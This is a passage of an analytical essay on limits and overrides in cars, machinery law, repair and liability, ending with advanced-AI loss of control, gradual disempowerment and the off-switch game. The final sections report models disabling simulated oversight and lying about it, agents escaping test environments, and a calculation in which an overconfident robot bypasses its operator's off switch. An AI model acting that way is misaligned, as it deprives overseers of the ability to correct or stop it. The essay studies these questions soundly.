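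NHTSA (2026) extended the public comment deadline by 30 days, to 26 August. At the start of December, Morrison said he hoped to issue final rules soon, according to IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉 Cybercab 合规路径将明确*. Until then, the pedal requirement stands. The brake proposal is one of six that NHTSA has made for vehicles without manual controls. Another, described in Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*, would drop the manual switches for turn signals and headlights.

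Some cars without pedals are already carrying passengers. In July, Amazon's Zoox received permission to charge for rides in vehicles that have four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel. It is allowed to deploy up to 2,500 of them over two years. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) quotes Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, who said there was "no data behind the promises" in the company's application.

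Tesla certified its Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, itself instead of asking for an exemption. In September NHTSA sent the company 21 questions about the certification. Tesla answered but asked the agency to keep the essential technical details confidential, according to Playtech's *Tesla vrea să țină secrete explicațiile despre siguranța Cybercab*.

None of this matches the fourth premise very well. Manufacturers are leaving the brake pedal out of a new kind of vehicle that has no driver, not removing it from disuse, since people still press it on every trip in an ordinary car. Few American buyers want this change. 24 часа's *Илон Мъск маха волана и педалите от Tesla Model Y* cites a 2026 Cox Automotive survey in which 10% of American car buyers wanted a fully driverless car without controls, down from 17% in 2016. Another 28% preferred one that let them intervene.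 For years the rules also discouraged removing the controls. Transport Topics reports that General Motors ended its driverless Origin in 2024 partly because of uncertainty over the missing controls.

A person can still lose the means to drive without going through the earlier steps. Tesla has begun offering the Cybercab to invited private customers near Austin for $29,990 plus $299 a month, with strict rules against modification or resale, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*. The car works only inside Tesla's robotaxi zones. It has no pedals, and a software update could not add them, so an owner who stopped paying would presumably have a car that nobody could drive, even if they remembered how.

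As long as ordinary cars are on sale, though, anyone who wants a brake pedal can buy a car that has one. The loss of control would be much harder to reverse if driverless vehicles replaced most other cars and young people stopped learning to drive. The brake proposal doesn't require that, but it would remove one obstacle to it.

### What the reversals have in common

People have taken back control several times. Congress barred regulators from requiring seat-belt interlocks little more than a year after the interlocks became compulsory, Xiaomi restored the horsepower of its customers' cars, DJI dropped its American flight blocks, Deere agreed to share the software that restarts tractors, and China ordered mechanical releases for car doors. These cases only partly fit the expectation that success depends on a visible restriction, an identifiable party who can lift it, a working alternative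 and organised users.

| Reversal | Was the restriction obvious? | Could one body lift it? | Was there a working alternative? | Did users organise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many wrote letters separately |
| Xiaomi's power cap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Loosely, online |
| DJI's flight blocks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little sign of it |
| Deere's repair locks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
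| Chinese car doors | Often only in an emergency | Yes | Yes | Little sign of it |

In every reversal, an identifiable body could act and a working alternative already existed. Organised users mattered less than one might expect, perhaps because a regulator or a company worried about its sales can bring about a reversal without them. Farmers were the best organised of these groups but waited years for a settlement, while Xiaomi customers won within days.

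These conditions do not guarantee success. HP's customers could see the restriction, knew which company to blame and had printers that had worked the day before, yet HP still blocks cheaper ink on later models. Xiaomi, by contrast, had little to gain from withholding horsepower that its customers had already paid for.

Slow losses of skill are likely to be harder to reverse, because nobody may notice them. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 34 examinations each without AI in the later period. At the old detection rate, each would have found adenomas in about ten patients, and at the new rate in about eight. No doctor could be expected to spot a difference of two, and the patients had no way of knowing. Nobody had decided that doctors should find fewer adenomas, so there was no decision to appeal. Once somebody had measured the drop, the hospitals could still respond by scheduling more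 examinations without AI.

Five reversals and a handful of transfers cannot show which way control is moving overall. These cases came to light because someone complained, sued, died or published a study, so they leave out any transfer that nobody noticed. The same bias hides reversals, since a carmaker that quietly drops an unpopular driver aid seldom makes the news. To find a trend, researchers would have to choose the machines before knowing what happened to them. For example, they could list every driver aid on sale in a given year and record ten years later which ones drivers could still switch off, which had become compulsory and which had disappeared.

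## When should the law forbid, allow or require such limits?

Legislators will decide much of what drivers can still switch off ten years from now. Drivers can break an ordinary speed limit, and some of those who do are punished. A law that put a hard limiter in every car would take that ability away. Rich's *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013) describes this as the difference between telling people they "shouldn't" do something and making sure they "can't".

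Rich, an American law professor, calls such a measure an *impossibility structure*. A government imposes it on everyone to prevent an offence rather than to catch the offender. A red-light camera does not qualify because a driver can still run the light. A court-ordered alcohol interlock does not qualify either, because a conviction has given the court a reason to restrict that driver. Section 24220 would qualify if it led to cars that would not start for drunk drivers, because it would restrict millions of people whom no court has found likely to offend.

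### Should people be able to break the law?

*Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?* (Brownsword, 2006) takes the moral objection to such limits from Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. The state conditions Alex, a violent teenager, so that he cannot bear to hurt anyone, and the prison chaplain complains that Alex can no longer make moral choices. Brownsword, a legal scholar, mostly agrees with the chaplain, but he rejects the idea that choosing to do wrong is better than being made to do right. Alex's victims have lives to lead too, and Brownsword writes that "Before there can be a moral life, there has to be life." He claims, more modestly, that people should do the right thing for the right reason, not because they have no alternative.

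In an ordinary legal system, citizens can shape their community by helping to make the rules and by deciding whether to obey them. Brownsword imagines a society run entirely by technology, in which they could do neither. Real limits rarely go that far. Europeans could lobby and vote on speed assistance before it became compulsory, and drivers can still override it. The owners of Xiaomi's SU7 Ultra had no say in the cap on their cars' power until they protested.

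Brownsword considers two compromises. The first is for the state to use technology only to catch offenders, leaving everyone free to offend. But if detection were almost certain, people would obey out of fear, and punishing a murderer does not bring back the victim. The second is for the state to make only the most serious crimes impossible. This would protect people better, but it would remove the choice whether to obey in the cases where respect for others matters most. He reaches no firm conclusion.

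His argument is weaker against a speed limiter than against the conditioning of Alex, because the limiter acts on the car, not the driver's mind. A driver who cannot exceed 30 mph can still make many good and bad choices, such as slowing down for a child at the kerb or tailgating.

Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, is more concerned about the total effect. Law relies on people to understand a rule and decide whether to follow it, while what Brownsword calls *technological management* removes that choice. Lucy concludes that a general shift from law to technological management would reduce human agency in the world. But he also notes that the technique is old, citing fences, safes and vehicle immobilisers. Few people think a safe wrongs a burglar by removing his choice not to steal. One more such barrier seems a small loss, although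 many small losses could add up.

A more practical objection is that rules need exceptions. Rich gives the example of a city that sets a speed limit on a road because most accidents there involve cars going faster. Some drivers could safely exceed the limit. Police and courts can use their discretion in such cases, but a limiter stops every driver from speeding. Laws against many other offences are even harder to build into a machine, because those offences depend on what the person intended.

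Disobedience can also expose a bad law, as Zittrain argued. Mildred and Richard Loving ended Virginia's ban on interracial marriage by challenging their convictions for breaking it. Rich worries that nobody could bring such a case against a law that machines enforced perfectly, and that people might not realise the government had removed an option. However, American drivers got rid of the seat-belt interlock mainly by complaining to Congress. Complaining is harder when people cannot see a limit or when it looks like a fault.

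The people an offence would hurt have the strongest reason to want it prevented, but they don't get to choose whether it is. Prevention can also be kinder to the offender. Rich reports that even a first arrest for drunk driving can cost more than $10,000, and that repeat offenders can lose their jobs if they go to prison. Prevention may also be fairer. Police choose where to set up checkpoints, and they typically arrest about 1% of the drivers they stop there. A device in every car would treat drivers equally, as long as its errors did not repeatedly affect the same people.

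Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times* describes a newspaper article that Rich published before his longer paper. He accepts perfect prevention for *strict-liability* crimes, for which a prosecutor does not have to prove what the offender was thinking, but considers it too great a threat to freedom for most other crimes. Speeding is usually a strict-liability offence, and detecting it requires measuring only the car's speed, not judging the driver's motives. A compulsory limiter is therefore acceptable in principle, though a particular limiter may not be accurate enough.

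### Technology paternalism

In *Technology paternalism*, Spiekermann and Pallas (2006) introduced that term for machines that act by themselves in ways that subordinate people. *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions* (Nova, 2008) describes one of their examples, a car that beeps when somebody has not fastened a seat belt. An earlier version of the 2006 paper, also titled *Technology Paternalism* (Pallas and Spiekermann, 2005), suggested a general "right for the last word" as a remedy.

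Whether a limit is paternalistic depends on whom it protects. Paternalism usually means interfering with people for their own good, so the word suits a seat-belt chime much better than a speed limiter that protects pedestrians. It does not really suit HP's cartridge check either, because the check mainly benefits HP, although the company cites the risk of viruses. A right to override the limit makes sense where the user bears most of the risk.

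People may also accept more paternalism in some places than in others. *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces* (2007), which draws on fieldwork in British road maintenance and construction, argues that paternalistic talk about health and safety helps make ubiquitous technologies seem legitimate. A worker who already has to wear a helmet may not mind a digger that stops when he gets too close. But his employer could also cite health and safety to justify tracking him all day.

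### A driver speeding to a hospital

Rich considers someone who breaks the speed limit to get an injured person to a hospital. Normally a prosecutor can decide not to charge the driver, or the driver can plead *necessity*, the defence that breaking the law avoided a greater harm. A hard limiter would prevent the speeding before anyone could consider the reason for it.

How much this matters depends on the journey. Suppose the hospital is ten miles away on roads with a 30 mph limit, and traffic allows a steady speed. The trip takes 20 minutes at 30 mph and a little over 13 at 45 mph. A limiter with no margin would delay the injured person by almost seven minutes, which could be fatal for someone bleeding heavily. With the 11 mph margin used in New York, the car could do 41 mph and arrive in under 15 minutes, less than a minute and a half later than at 45 mph.

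But a frightened driver doing 45 mph through a town endangers every pedestrian on the route and may be wrong about how urgent the injury is. An ambulance crew might also be able to start treatment sooner. Still, the driver knows something that the car cannot sense. A soft limit suits this case because the driver can override it and a court can judge the excuse later.

In Rich's other, harder example, a man who has drunk too much is the only person available to drive his pregnant wife to a hospital. An override would rely on his judgement, which alcohol has impaired. Rich adds that without an override, people who might have to drive in an emergency would have a reason to stay sober. This reasoning does not apply to speeding, because people cannot plan for the accident that makes them hurry.

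A legislature has good grounds to require a hard limit when the danger falls mainly on other people, the machine can reliably measure what it must, and a mistaken block leaves everyone safe. A press guard meets these conditions, but a speed limiter does not fully meet them because its map can be wrong and a mistaken block can endanger a driver who is overtaking. Any law requiring a speed limiter should therefore also require an override that works within seconds. Where the risk is mostly the user's own, the law can let buyers decide whether to accept limits they know about. It should forbid limits that can trap people, as China's door standard aims to do, and it should also forbid repair locks that sellers hide from buyers.

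### Who must control a moving car

Existing law does not follow these lines neatly. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must "at all times be able to control his vehicle". Taken literally, this could rule out a car that overrules its driver. In 2014, Germany, Italy and France pushed for a change so that their carmakers could sell more automated cars, according to The Star's *Cars could drive themselves sooner than expected after European push* (2014).

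The resulting amendment, which has applied since 2016, does not guarantee drivers an override. If a system meets the international technical rules for vehicles, it counts as compatible with the driver's control under the treaty, even if the driver cannot overrule it. Only a system that does not meet those rules has to let the driver override it or switch it off. Whether drivers are guaranteed an override in a system that meets the rules therefore depends on what the rules require for that kind of system.

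A later amendment, Article 34 bis, allows cars without drivers. Under the text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021), the requirement for a driver counts as met while an automated system is driving, provided the system complies with the technical rules and with the country's own laws on its use. The amendment took effect on 14 July 2022, according to *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The permission applies only within the country whose laws allow the system, so a driverless car that is legal in one country may be illegal in the next.

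In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global technical rules for fully automated driving, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). The rules require the systems to drive at least as well as a competent human and to record data relevant to safety, Autonomous Vehicle International reports.

The Vienna Convention mainly protects other people on the road by requiring that a driver or an approved system be in control. It gives a passenger no right to stop the car and does not settle who may change the car's software after sale. The United States is not a party to it.

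### Factory machines and AI systems

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace a 2006 directive from January 2027. To protect workers and others near a machine, it requires both limits and exceptions to them. Guards must not be easy to bypass. If a job can be done only with a guard open, the machine must have a restricted set-up mode, which gives workers less reason to defeat the guard.

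Most machines must also have an emergency stop that works in every mode. The exceptions include machines on which a stop button would not reduce the danger. The manufacturer must ensure that the control system logs changes to safety software for five years after each upload. National authorities can use the log to check whether the machine complies, but the regulation gives an injured worker no direct right to see it. Cars, trains and aircraft are largely outside the regulation because they have their own rules.

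Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. They now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as some in education and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The European Commission must specify which duties may be limited for such products, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU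 AI Act Timeline* (2026), so it is not yet clear how much of Article 14 will apply to them.

Few of the limits on everyday machines come directly under Article 14 of the EU AI Act. A mechanical governor or a simple interlock follows fixed rules that people wrote, so it is not an AI system. For cars, trains and aircraft, the Act only requires the Commission to take its requirements into account when writing future technical rules. Even where Article 14 applies, it gives the power to overrule the machine to whoever oversees it, who may be an employee in a control room rather than the person stuck at a locked door.

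### Locks, data and repair

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets people who own, rent or lease connected products obtain the data that their use generates and have the maker send it to a repairer of their choice. The user and the maker may agree to restrict this if sharing the data would undermine the product's security and seriously endanger people. The Act may give a farmer whose tractor has stopped access to the fault code, but it gives no right to the software that clears the fault.

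An EU directive on repair, which member states had to apply from July 2026, covers a short list of goods that includes washing machines and phones but not cars, tractors or trains. Makers of the listed goods may not use software to obstruct repairs without a legitimate and objective reason.

In the United States, copyright law is the main obstacle to removing such limits. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to break a digital lock that controls access to copyrighted work, which includes the software in a tractor. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions. The current ones allow owners to break the locks on cars and farm vehicles for diagnosis, repair or lawful modification.

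The exemptions cover breaking a lock but not selling the tools to do it, and Rich points out that the Act makes creating such software a crime. A farmer who cannot program will therefore find this right hard to use. The exemptions also do not require manufacturers to help, which is why Deere's settlement matters so much to its customers. The courts have sometimes limited the Act's reach. In 2004, an appeals court lifted an order barring a company from selling chips that let other firms' toner cartridges work in Lexmark printers.

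### Who pays after a false block or an override

Courts have had few chances to decide who is liable when a machine wrongly blocks its operator or acts without cause. In one American case, Nissan drivers sued, saying their cars' automatic emergency brakes had come on when nothing was in the way. In November 2024, a federal appeals court set aside the order that had let them sue as groups, partly because Nissan had changed the software over the years and the drivers might not all have had the same defect. The court did not decide whether the brakes were faulty.

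European claimants will soon be in a stronger position. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for a harmful update. It also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and sometimes presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the injured person to prove one. But it covers death, injury and damage to property or data, not purely financial loss, so a driver could claim if a false block left him in the path of a lorry and he was hurt, but a nurse could not claim for a day's pay lost because her car would not start.

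Compulsory limits create another gap, because under the same directive a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect resulted from following the law. If a legislature required a hard limit and specified it badly, the injured person might have no claim against the carmaker. Federal rules can have a similar effect in the United States. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court stopped an injured driver from suing Honda for not fitting an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints. A legislature that imposes a hard limit should therefore say who compensates the people whom the limit wrongly blocks.

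One decided court case about an override arose from a 2019 crash in Florida. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. He dropped his phone and reached for it with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame.

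In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the blame for a crash involving Autopilot, and the driver the rest. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. The victims' lawyers had argued that Tesla should have kept drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Tesla said it would appeal, and one jury's verdict does not bind other courts. But the verdict suggests that manufacturers may face claims for leaving out a limit as well as for including one that goes wrong, and that an override does not automatically shift all the blame to the person who used it.

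### Notice, appeal and records

People can follow rules only if they can know them in advance, if the rules stay fairly constant and if officials enforce them as written. Lucy includes these among the conditions of the rule of law. *Technological management and the rule of law*, a later paper by Brownsword, examines how such principles might apply when technology replaces rules. Applied to machines, these principles suggest that a seller should disclose every limit, and who can change it, before the sale, and give notice before an update tightens one. A limiter that applies a service road's speed limit to the motorway beside it goes against these principles because it enforces a limit that no authority set for the motorway.

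When a machine blocks an action, the operator needs to know that it is applying a limit and has not broken down. The display should show what the machine sensed and how to retest or override the block. Without this information, a driver may waste time looking for a fault, as the mechanics did with the Polish trains.

People usually cannot appeal before a machine blocks them. Rich compares an alcohol sensor with the suspension of a driving licence, which the US Supreme Court has twice allowed states to impose before a hearing. He argues that requiring a hearing before the sensor could stop a car from starting would make it useless, but that a wrongly blocked driver should get a hearing afterwards, with some remedy. He expects each mistaken block to last no longer than it takes to repair the sensor. That may be too optimistic if the sensor is working as designed but keeps misreading the same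 person. For the hearing to be useful, whoever decides the case would need the power to order a change to the device as well as to award money.

The driver also needs evidence, so Rich wants the device to record how it reached its decision. An alcohol sensor would have to record at least the reading, the threshold and the software version. But such a log could also show that somebody regularly drives after a legal drink at lunch, which an insurer or an advertiser would like to know. Rich doubts that removing names would protect people. A law could instead require that the log stay in the car, that the driver get a copy on request, that anyone else need the driver's consent or a court order to read it, and that the car delete it once the time for complaints has passed.

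Rich also considers an emergency override that alerts the police, who would check whether the driver was sober. He rejects it because drunk drivers would use it too often, and because a sober driver might find the police encounter worse than being blocked from driving. With a private log, that driver would avoid the police but still could not start the car that night.

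## How far do these cases resemble loss of control over advanced AI?

When a car wrongly prevents a sober driver from starting it, the driver loses the use of one car for one night. Researchers who study advanced AI use "loss of control" for something much larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) applies the term to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

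No everyday machine described so far meets that definition. Two crews lost control of their aircraft to MCAS, but regulators could still ground every other 737 MAX.

### Resisting control and ceasing to use it

The international report distinguishes two kinds of loss of control. In *active* loss of control, AI systems themselves undermine human control, for example by evading the people who monitor them or by resisting shutdown. In *passive* loss of control, people adopt AI so widely, and rely on it so heavily for decisions, that they stop exercising the control they still formally have.

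For an active loss of control to occur, AI systems must be able to undermine control and tend to use that ability, and somebody must have deployed them where they have the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what it has permission to do. A chatbot that answers questions about parcels has far fewer opportunities than an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) that can rent computers and run code on them.

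Experts disagree widely about how likely an active loss of control is. Some think AI could cause human extinction, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions.

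Everyday machines provide evidence mainly about passive loss of control. A door latch or a speed limiter can leave a person helpless, but it does not try to stay in charge.

### Wiener's car and the sorcerer's apprentice

The worry about losing control of machines is older than modern AI. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it out in a 1959 lecture, published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He rejected the idea that a machine can do only what people have put into it. Draughts programs that learned from their own games could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play.

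Norbert Wiener accepted that people might be able to understand any machine they built, given enough time, but argued that they might not understand it soon enough. By the time a driver reacts and stops a car, he wrote, it may already have hit a wall.

Wiener also recognized that a working off switch is not enough to keep control of a machine. He compared the problem with ataxia, in which a patient has sound muscles but cannot stand because they send back no reliable sense of position. The operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem, since their pumps worked but their instruments gave misleading readings.

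Wiener judged a machine's speed relative to how quickly people find out what is going wrong. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, the boy nearly drowns because he cannot stop an enchanted broom from fetching water. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

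Qantas 72 fits Wiener's argument about speed closely but his concern about purpose less well, because the software's purpose was exactly what Airbus intended, although it acted on a false reading. That concern applies better to machines that learn.

### What a speed limiter cannot do

Liu and Xu distinguish automation, which follows fixed rules and gives predictable results, from the autonomy of AI systems that perform tasks independently and may reach decisions in ways people cannot easily follow. Real products can mix the two. A car may use learned software to read a road sign and then apply a fixed rule to the number. Still, a map-based speed limiter and an AI agent differ in ways that matter for control:

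| | Speed limiter | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its behaviour | A rule that engineers wrote | Training, whose results developers cannot fully predict |
| Means available | Reducing engine power, sometimes braking | Whatever its tools and permissions allow |
| Aim | None of its own | A task, possibly in a form nobody intended |
| When a person blocks it | Waits until its condition holds again | May find another route to the same result |
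| Correcting a mistake | Change the map or the rule | Retrain or restrict it, then test whether that worked |

An experiment described in the international report illustrates the third row. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game, but the coin was always in the same place during training. When they moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location, although no engineer had written a rule to go there. A limiter with an outdated map also makes mistakes, but a mechanic can find the error by looking up the map entry.

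MCAS only repeated a single action under fixed conditions, although it may seem to have resisted its pilots. Once a crew had cut power to the stabiliser motor, MCAS did not switch to another way of lowering the nose. An agent whose task required a lower nose, and which had access to other controls, might have used them. Blocking one method may therefore not be enough to stop an AI agent.

Another way to compare the two machines is to use a theory of *meaningful human control*, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take as their starting point. The theory sets two conditions. The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to properly understand what it can do and what effects it might have, both technically and morally.

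A speed limiter can fail the tracking condition badly, as it does with the overtaking driver, but it usually passes the tracing condition because an engineer can explain why it held the car back. Advanced AI may do better on tracking, because a system that understands language can take in reasons that no limiter could sense. Tracing is harder with advanced AI, because researchers often cannot work out how a model got from a particular input to its output.

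### An adviser with no controls

People can also lose control to a system that blocks nothing. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers an AI that can only talk. Its influence grows as its user stops second-guessing it, and its answers affect how quickly that happens. A safety test before launch might show that no single answer can do much harm, but that result depends on how closely people check the answers, which changes with use.

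Suppose 1% of an adviser's answers are wrong, and a user who checks an answer always spots a mistake. A new user who checks 95% of the answers will act on about one wrong answer for every 2,000 received. After a few good months, the same user checks only 5% and acts on about 19 wrong answers for every 2,000. The adviser's mistakes now do 19 times as much damage, even though it is as accurate as before.

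The Polish endoscopists could ignore the marks on their screens, but their detection rate without AI may still have fallen. The international report also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. People kept their authority in both cases, but they used it less or may have become less able to use it well.

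Relying on advice is not always a loss of control. A patient who follows a good doctor's instructions has not been disempowered. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, does not treat deference as a problem in itself and raises more concern about competition. It argues that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, important work could move away from those values while people are still taking part in it.

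### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this concern to whole societies in *Position*. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through a series of modest improvements in AI, even if no AI system seizes power. They call this *gradual disempowerment*.

The argument is that these institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers, and governments need people who pay taxes and staff their offices. This gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content even when nobody is voting. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, that reason weakens. A company that keeps humans in charge may lose to competitors that don't, and a government that depends less on its citizens may listen to them less.

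Losses in one area could also worsen losses in the others. People with less economic power would have less political influence, and AI-produced culture might persuade them that the change was acceptable. The result could be permanent, even though each step had looked sensible to whoever took it.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system optimising for a goal could produce the same outcome as the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, though by a different process. In both cases, people would keep formal authority, but it would no longer have any effect. A driver with no time to cancel emergency braking is in this position for half a second, while in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario a whole electorate could be in it indefinitely.

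### Who would hold the power instead?

Critics of the argument doubt that everyone would lose. The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, presented as rough notes, argues that the most convincing versions either require *misaligned* AI, whose behaviour conflicts with what people intend, or end with power concentrated among a few humans. If wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. Governments could tax AI earnings, and people with money would still choose which culture to consume.

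The essay also asks how competition could disempower the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If their AI were truthful and did what they wanted, it would warn them of the danger, and such a small group should be able to coordinate. The essay guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

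Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. An AI that does what its developer asks could still help a company exploit its customers or outcompete more careful rivals. If alignment instead means serving humanity's considered interests, gradual disempowerment requires misaligned AI almost by definition.

Everyday machines partly support the critics' view, because control over them has mostly passed to an identifiable organisation, as it did from farmers to Deere and its dealers. That might not reassure a farmer, and the essay itself treats concentrated power as a serious danger.

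Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out resistance that slows it, such as protest, political conflict or changing opinions of the technology. Jedlička also expects that the anticipation of very advanced AI could cause an abrupt social upheaval before the technology arrives.

The protests against the seat-belt interlock and those that made Xiaomi retreat over horsepower are good examples of the resistance Jedlička has in mind. But Congress answered the letters because it needed votes, and Xiaomi gave in because it needed customers. Kulveit and colleagues predict that institutions will need people less. If they are right, these successes are weak evidence that later protests would work, because they happened when institutions still depended on people.

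The critical essay also argues for waiting, because a gradual problem should become clearer as it develops and people could respond better later, with more advanced AI to help them. Waiting worked for restrictions people could see, but they may not notice a loss of skill like the endoscopists'. Waiting is therefore reasonable only if somebody is measuring what people can still do without the machine.

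The everyday cases, such as ships that need radar to keep to their timetables, support the dependence part of the gradual disempowerment argument. They do not test its central claim, because none of these machines has made a government or an economy stop needing people.

The essay's most basic objection is that handing decisions to AI could be good for people. Auto GCAS has saved pilots who could not have saved themselves, and a well-aligned AI might similarly make better decisions than selfish or incompetent humans. But a fighter pilot can override Auto GCAS, and engineers can check its decisions against the terrain, while nobody has an equally simple way to check whether an AI is governing well.

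### The off-switch game

Whether an AI would let people stop it depends partly on its goal. A robot with the fixed goal of fetching coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, even if it has no fear of death, because it cannot fetch coffee while it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) examined in *The Off-Switch Game* whether a different kind of goal would remove this incentive.

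In their game, the robot aims to benefit a person but is unsure what she wants. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait, leaving her free to switch it off.

Suppose the action would be worth 10 to her if it suits her and −20 if it does not, and the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that it suits her. Switching off is worth 0. The other two choices are worth, on average:

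acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

waiting, if she always judges correctly: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot does better by waiting for the person's decision, because she will stop the action only if it would harm her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot unsure whether its action is good or bad always gains by leaving the switch to a person who judges perfectly.

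People make mistakes, however, so the next table assumes that she mistakenly stops good actions and allows bad ones equally often. It also shows a robot that is 98% sure instead of 80%.

| | Robot 80% sure | Robot 98% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at once | 4 | 9.4 |
| Waiting, if she is never wrong | 8 | 9.8 |
| Waiting, if she is wrong 2% of the time | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Waiting, if she is wrong 10% of the time | 6.8 | 8.8 |
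| Waiting, if she is wrong 40% of the time | 3.2 | 5.7 |

The less certain robot should defer to its operator unless she is wrong more than a third of the time, while the more certain one should bypass her once she is wrong more than about 4% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern when they model the person more realistically, with fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A completely certain robot will defer only to someone who never makes mistakes.

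Sometimes the robot should ignore the person. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. The danger is an overconfident robot. If the true chance of success is 80% but the robot believes it is 98%, it will bypass a person who errs 10% of the time, and she will get an average value of 4 instead of 6.8.

The off-switch game uses the same calculation as the simple rule for overrides. A speed limiter's designer does this calculation before anyone buys the car, but in the off-switch game the machine does it and may remove the override if the result favours removal.

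Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. A very uncertain robot keeps asking for permission or chooses badly, which makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could learn this another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

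Later work has changed the mathematics. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the person's preferences as set by chance before the robot moves. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes that setting as artificial and lets the person send the robot a message, which she has no reason to falsify. These models help explain which goals would make a machine accept correction, but they cannot show that a particular AI system has such a goal, because developers cannot simply write one into the system and confirm that training has preserved it.

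### Refusing a user and refusing a developer

When a chatbot refuses to help someone make a weapon, it is normally applying a limit that its developer intended. The user is the operator, and the developer is like a company that fits speed limiters to its vans. The chatbot may also refuse harmless requests, and the user may have nowhere to appeal these false blocks. But people at the developer chose the limit and can change it.

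An AI that kept running after its developer ordered it to stop would be different, because it would not be carrying out any human's decision. A user might not be able to tell this kind of refusal from one the developer intended, just as the Polish mechanics could not tell a lock from a breakdown. One test is whether the refusal ends when the developer changes the model's instructions and retrains it.

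A company might also want its AI to refuse instructions from some of its own staff, much as a bank does not want one clerk to be able to empty the vault. Humans still control such a limit as long as the company can stop or change the system through its proper procedures. The EU's AI Act also addresses who can intervene, by requiring stop controls for the people who oversee high-risk systems.

The international report describes laboratory tests in which AI models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The instruction invited extreme behaviour and the setting was artificial, so the result is better evidence of what models can do than of how often they would do it.

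In February 2026 the same report concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at a high enough level to cause it. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These were missed blocks, because barriers meant to contain the agents failed. They are more worrying than a speed limiter that fails to hold a car on a hill, because the agents' own actions took them past the barrier. But escaping from a test is different from defying an order to shut down, and the disclosures do not by themselves establish that people could not regain control.

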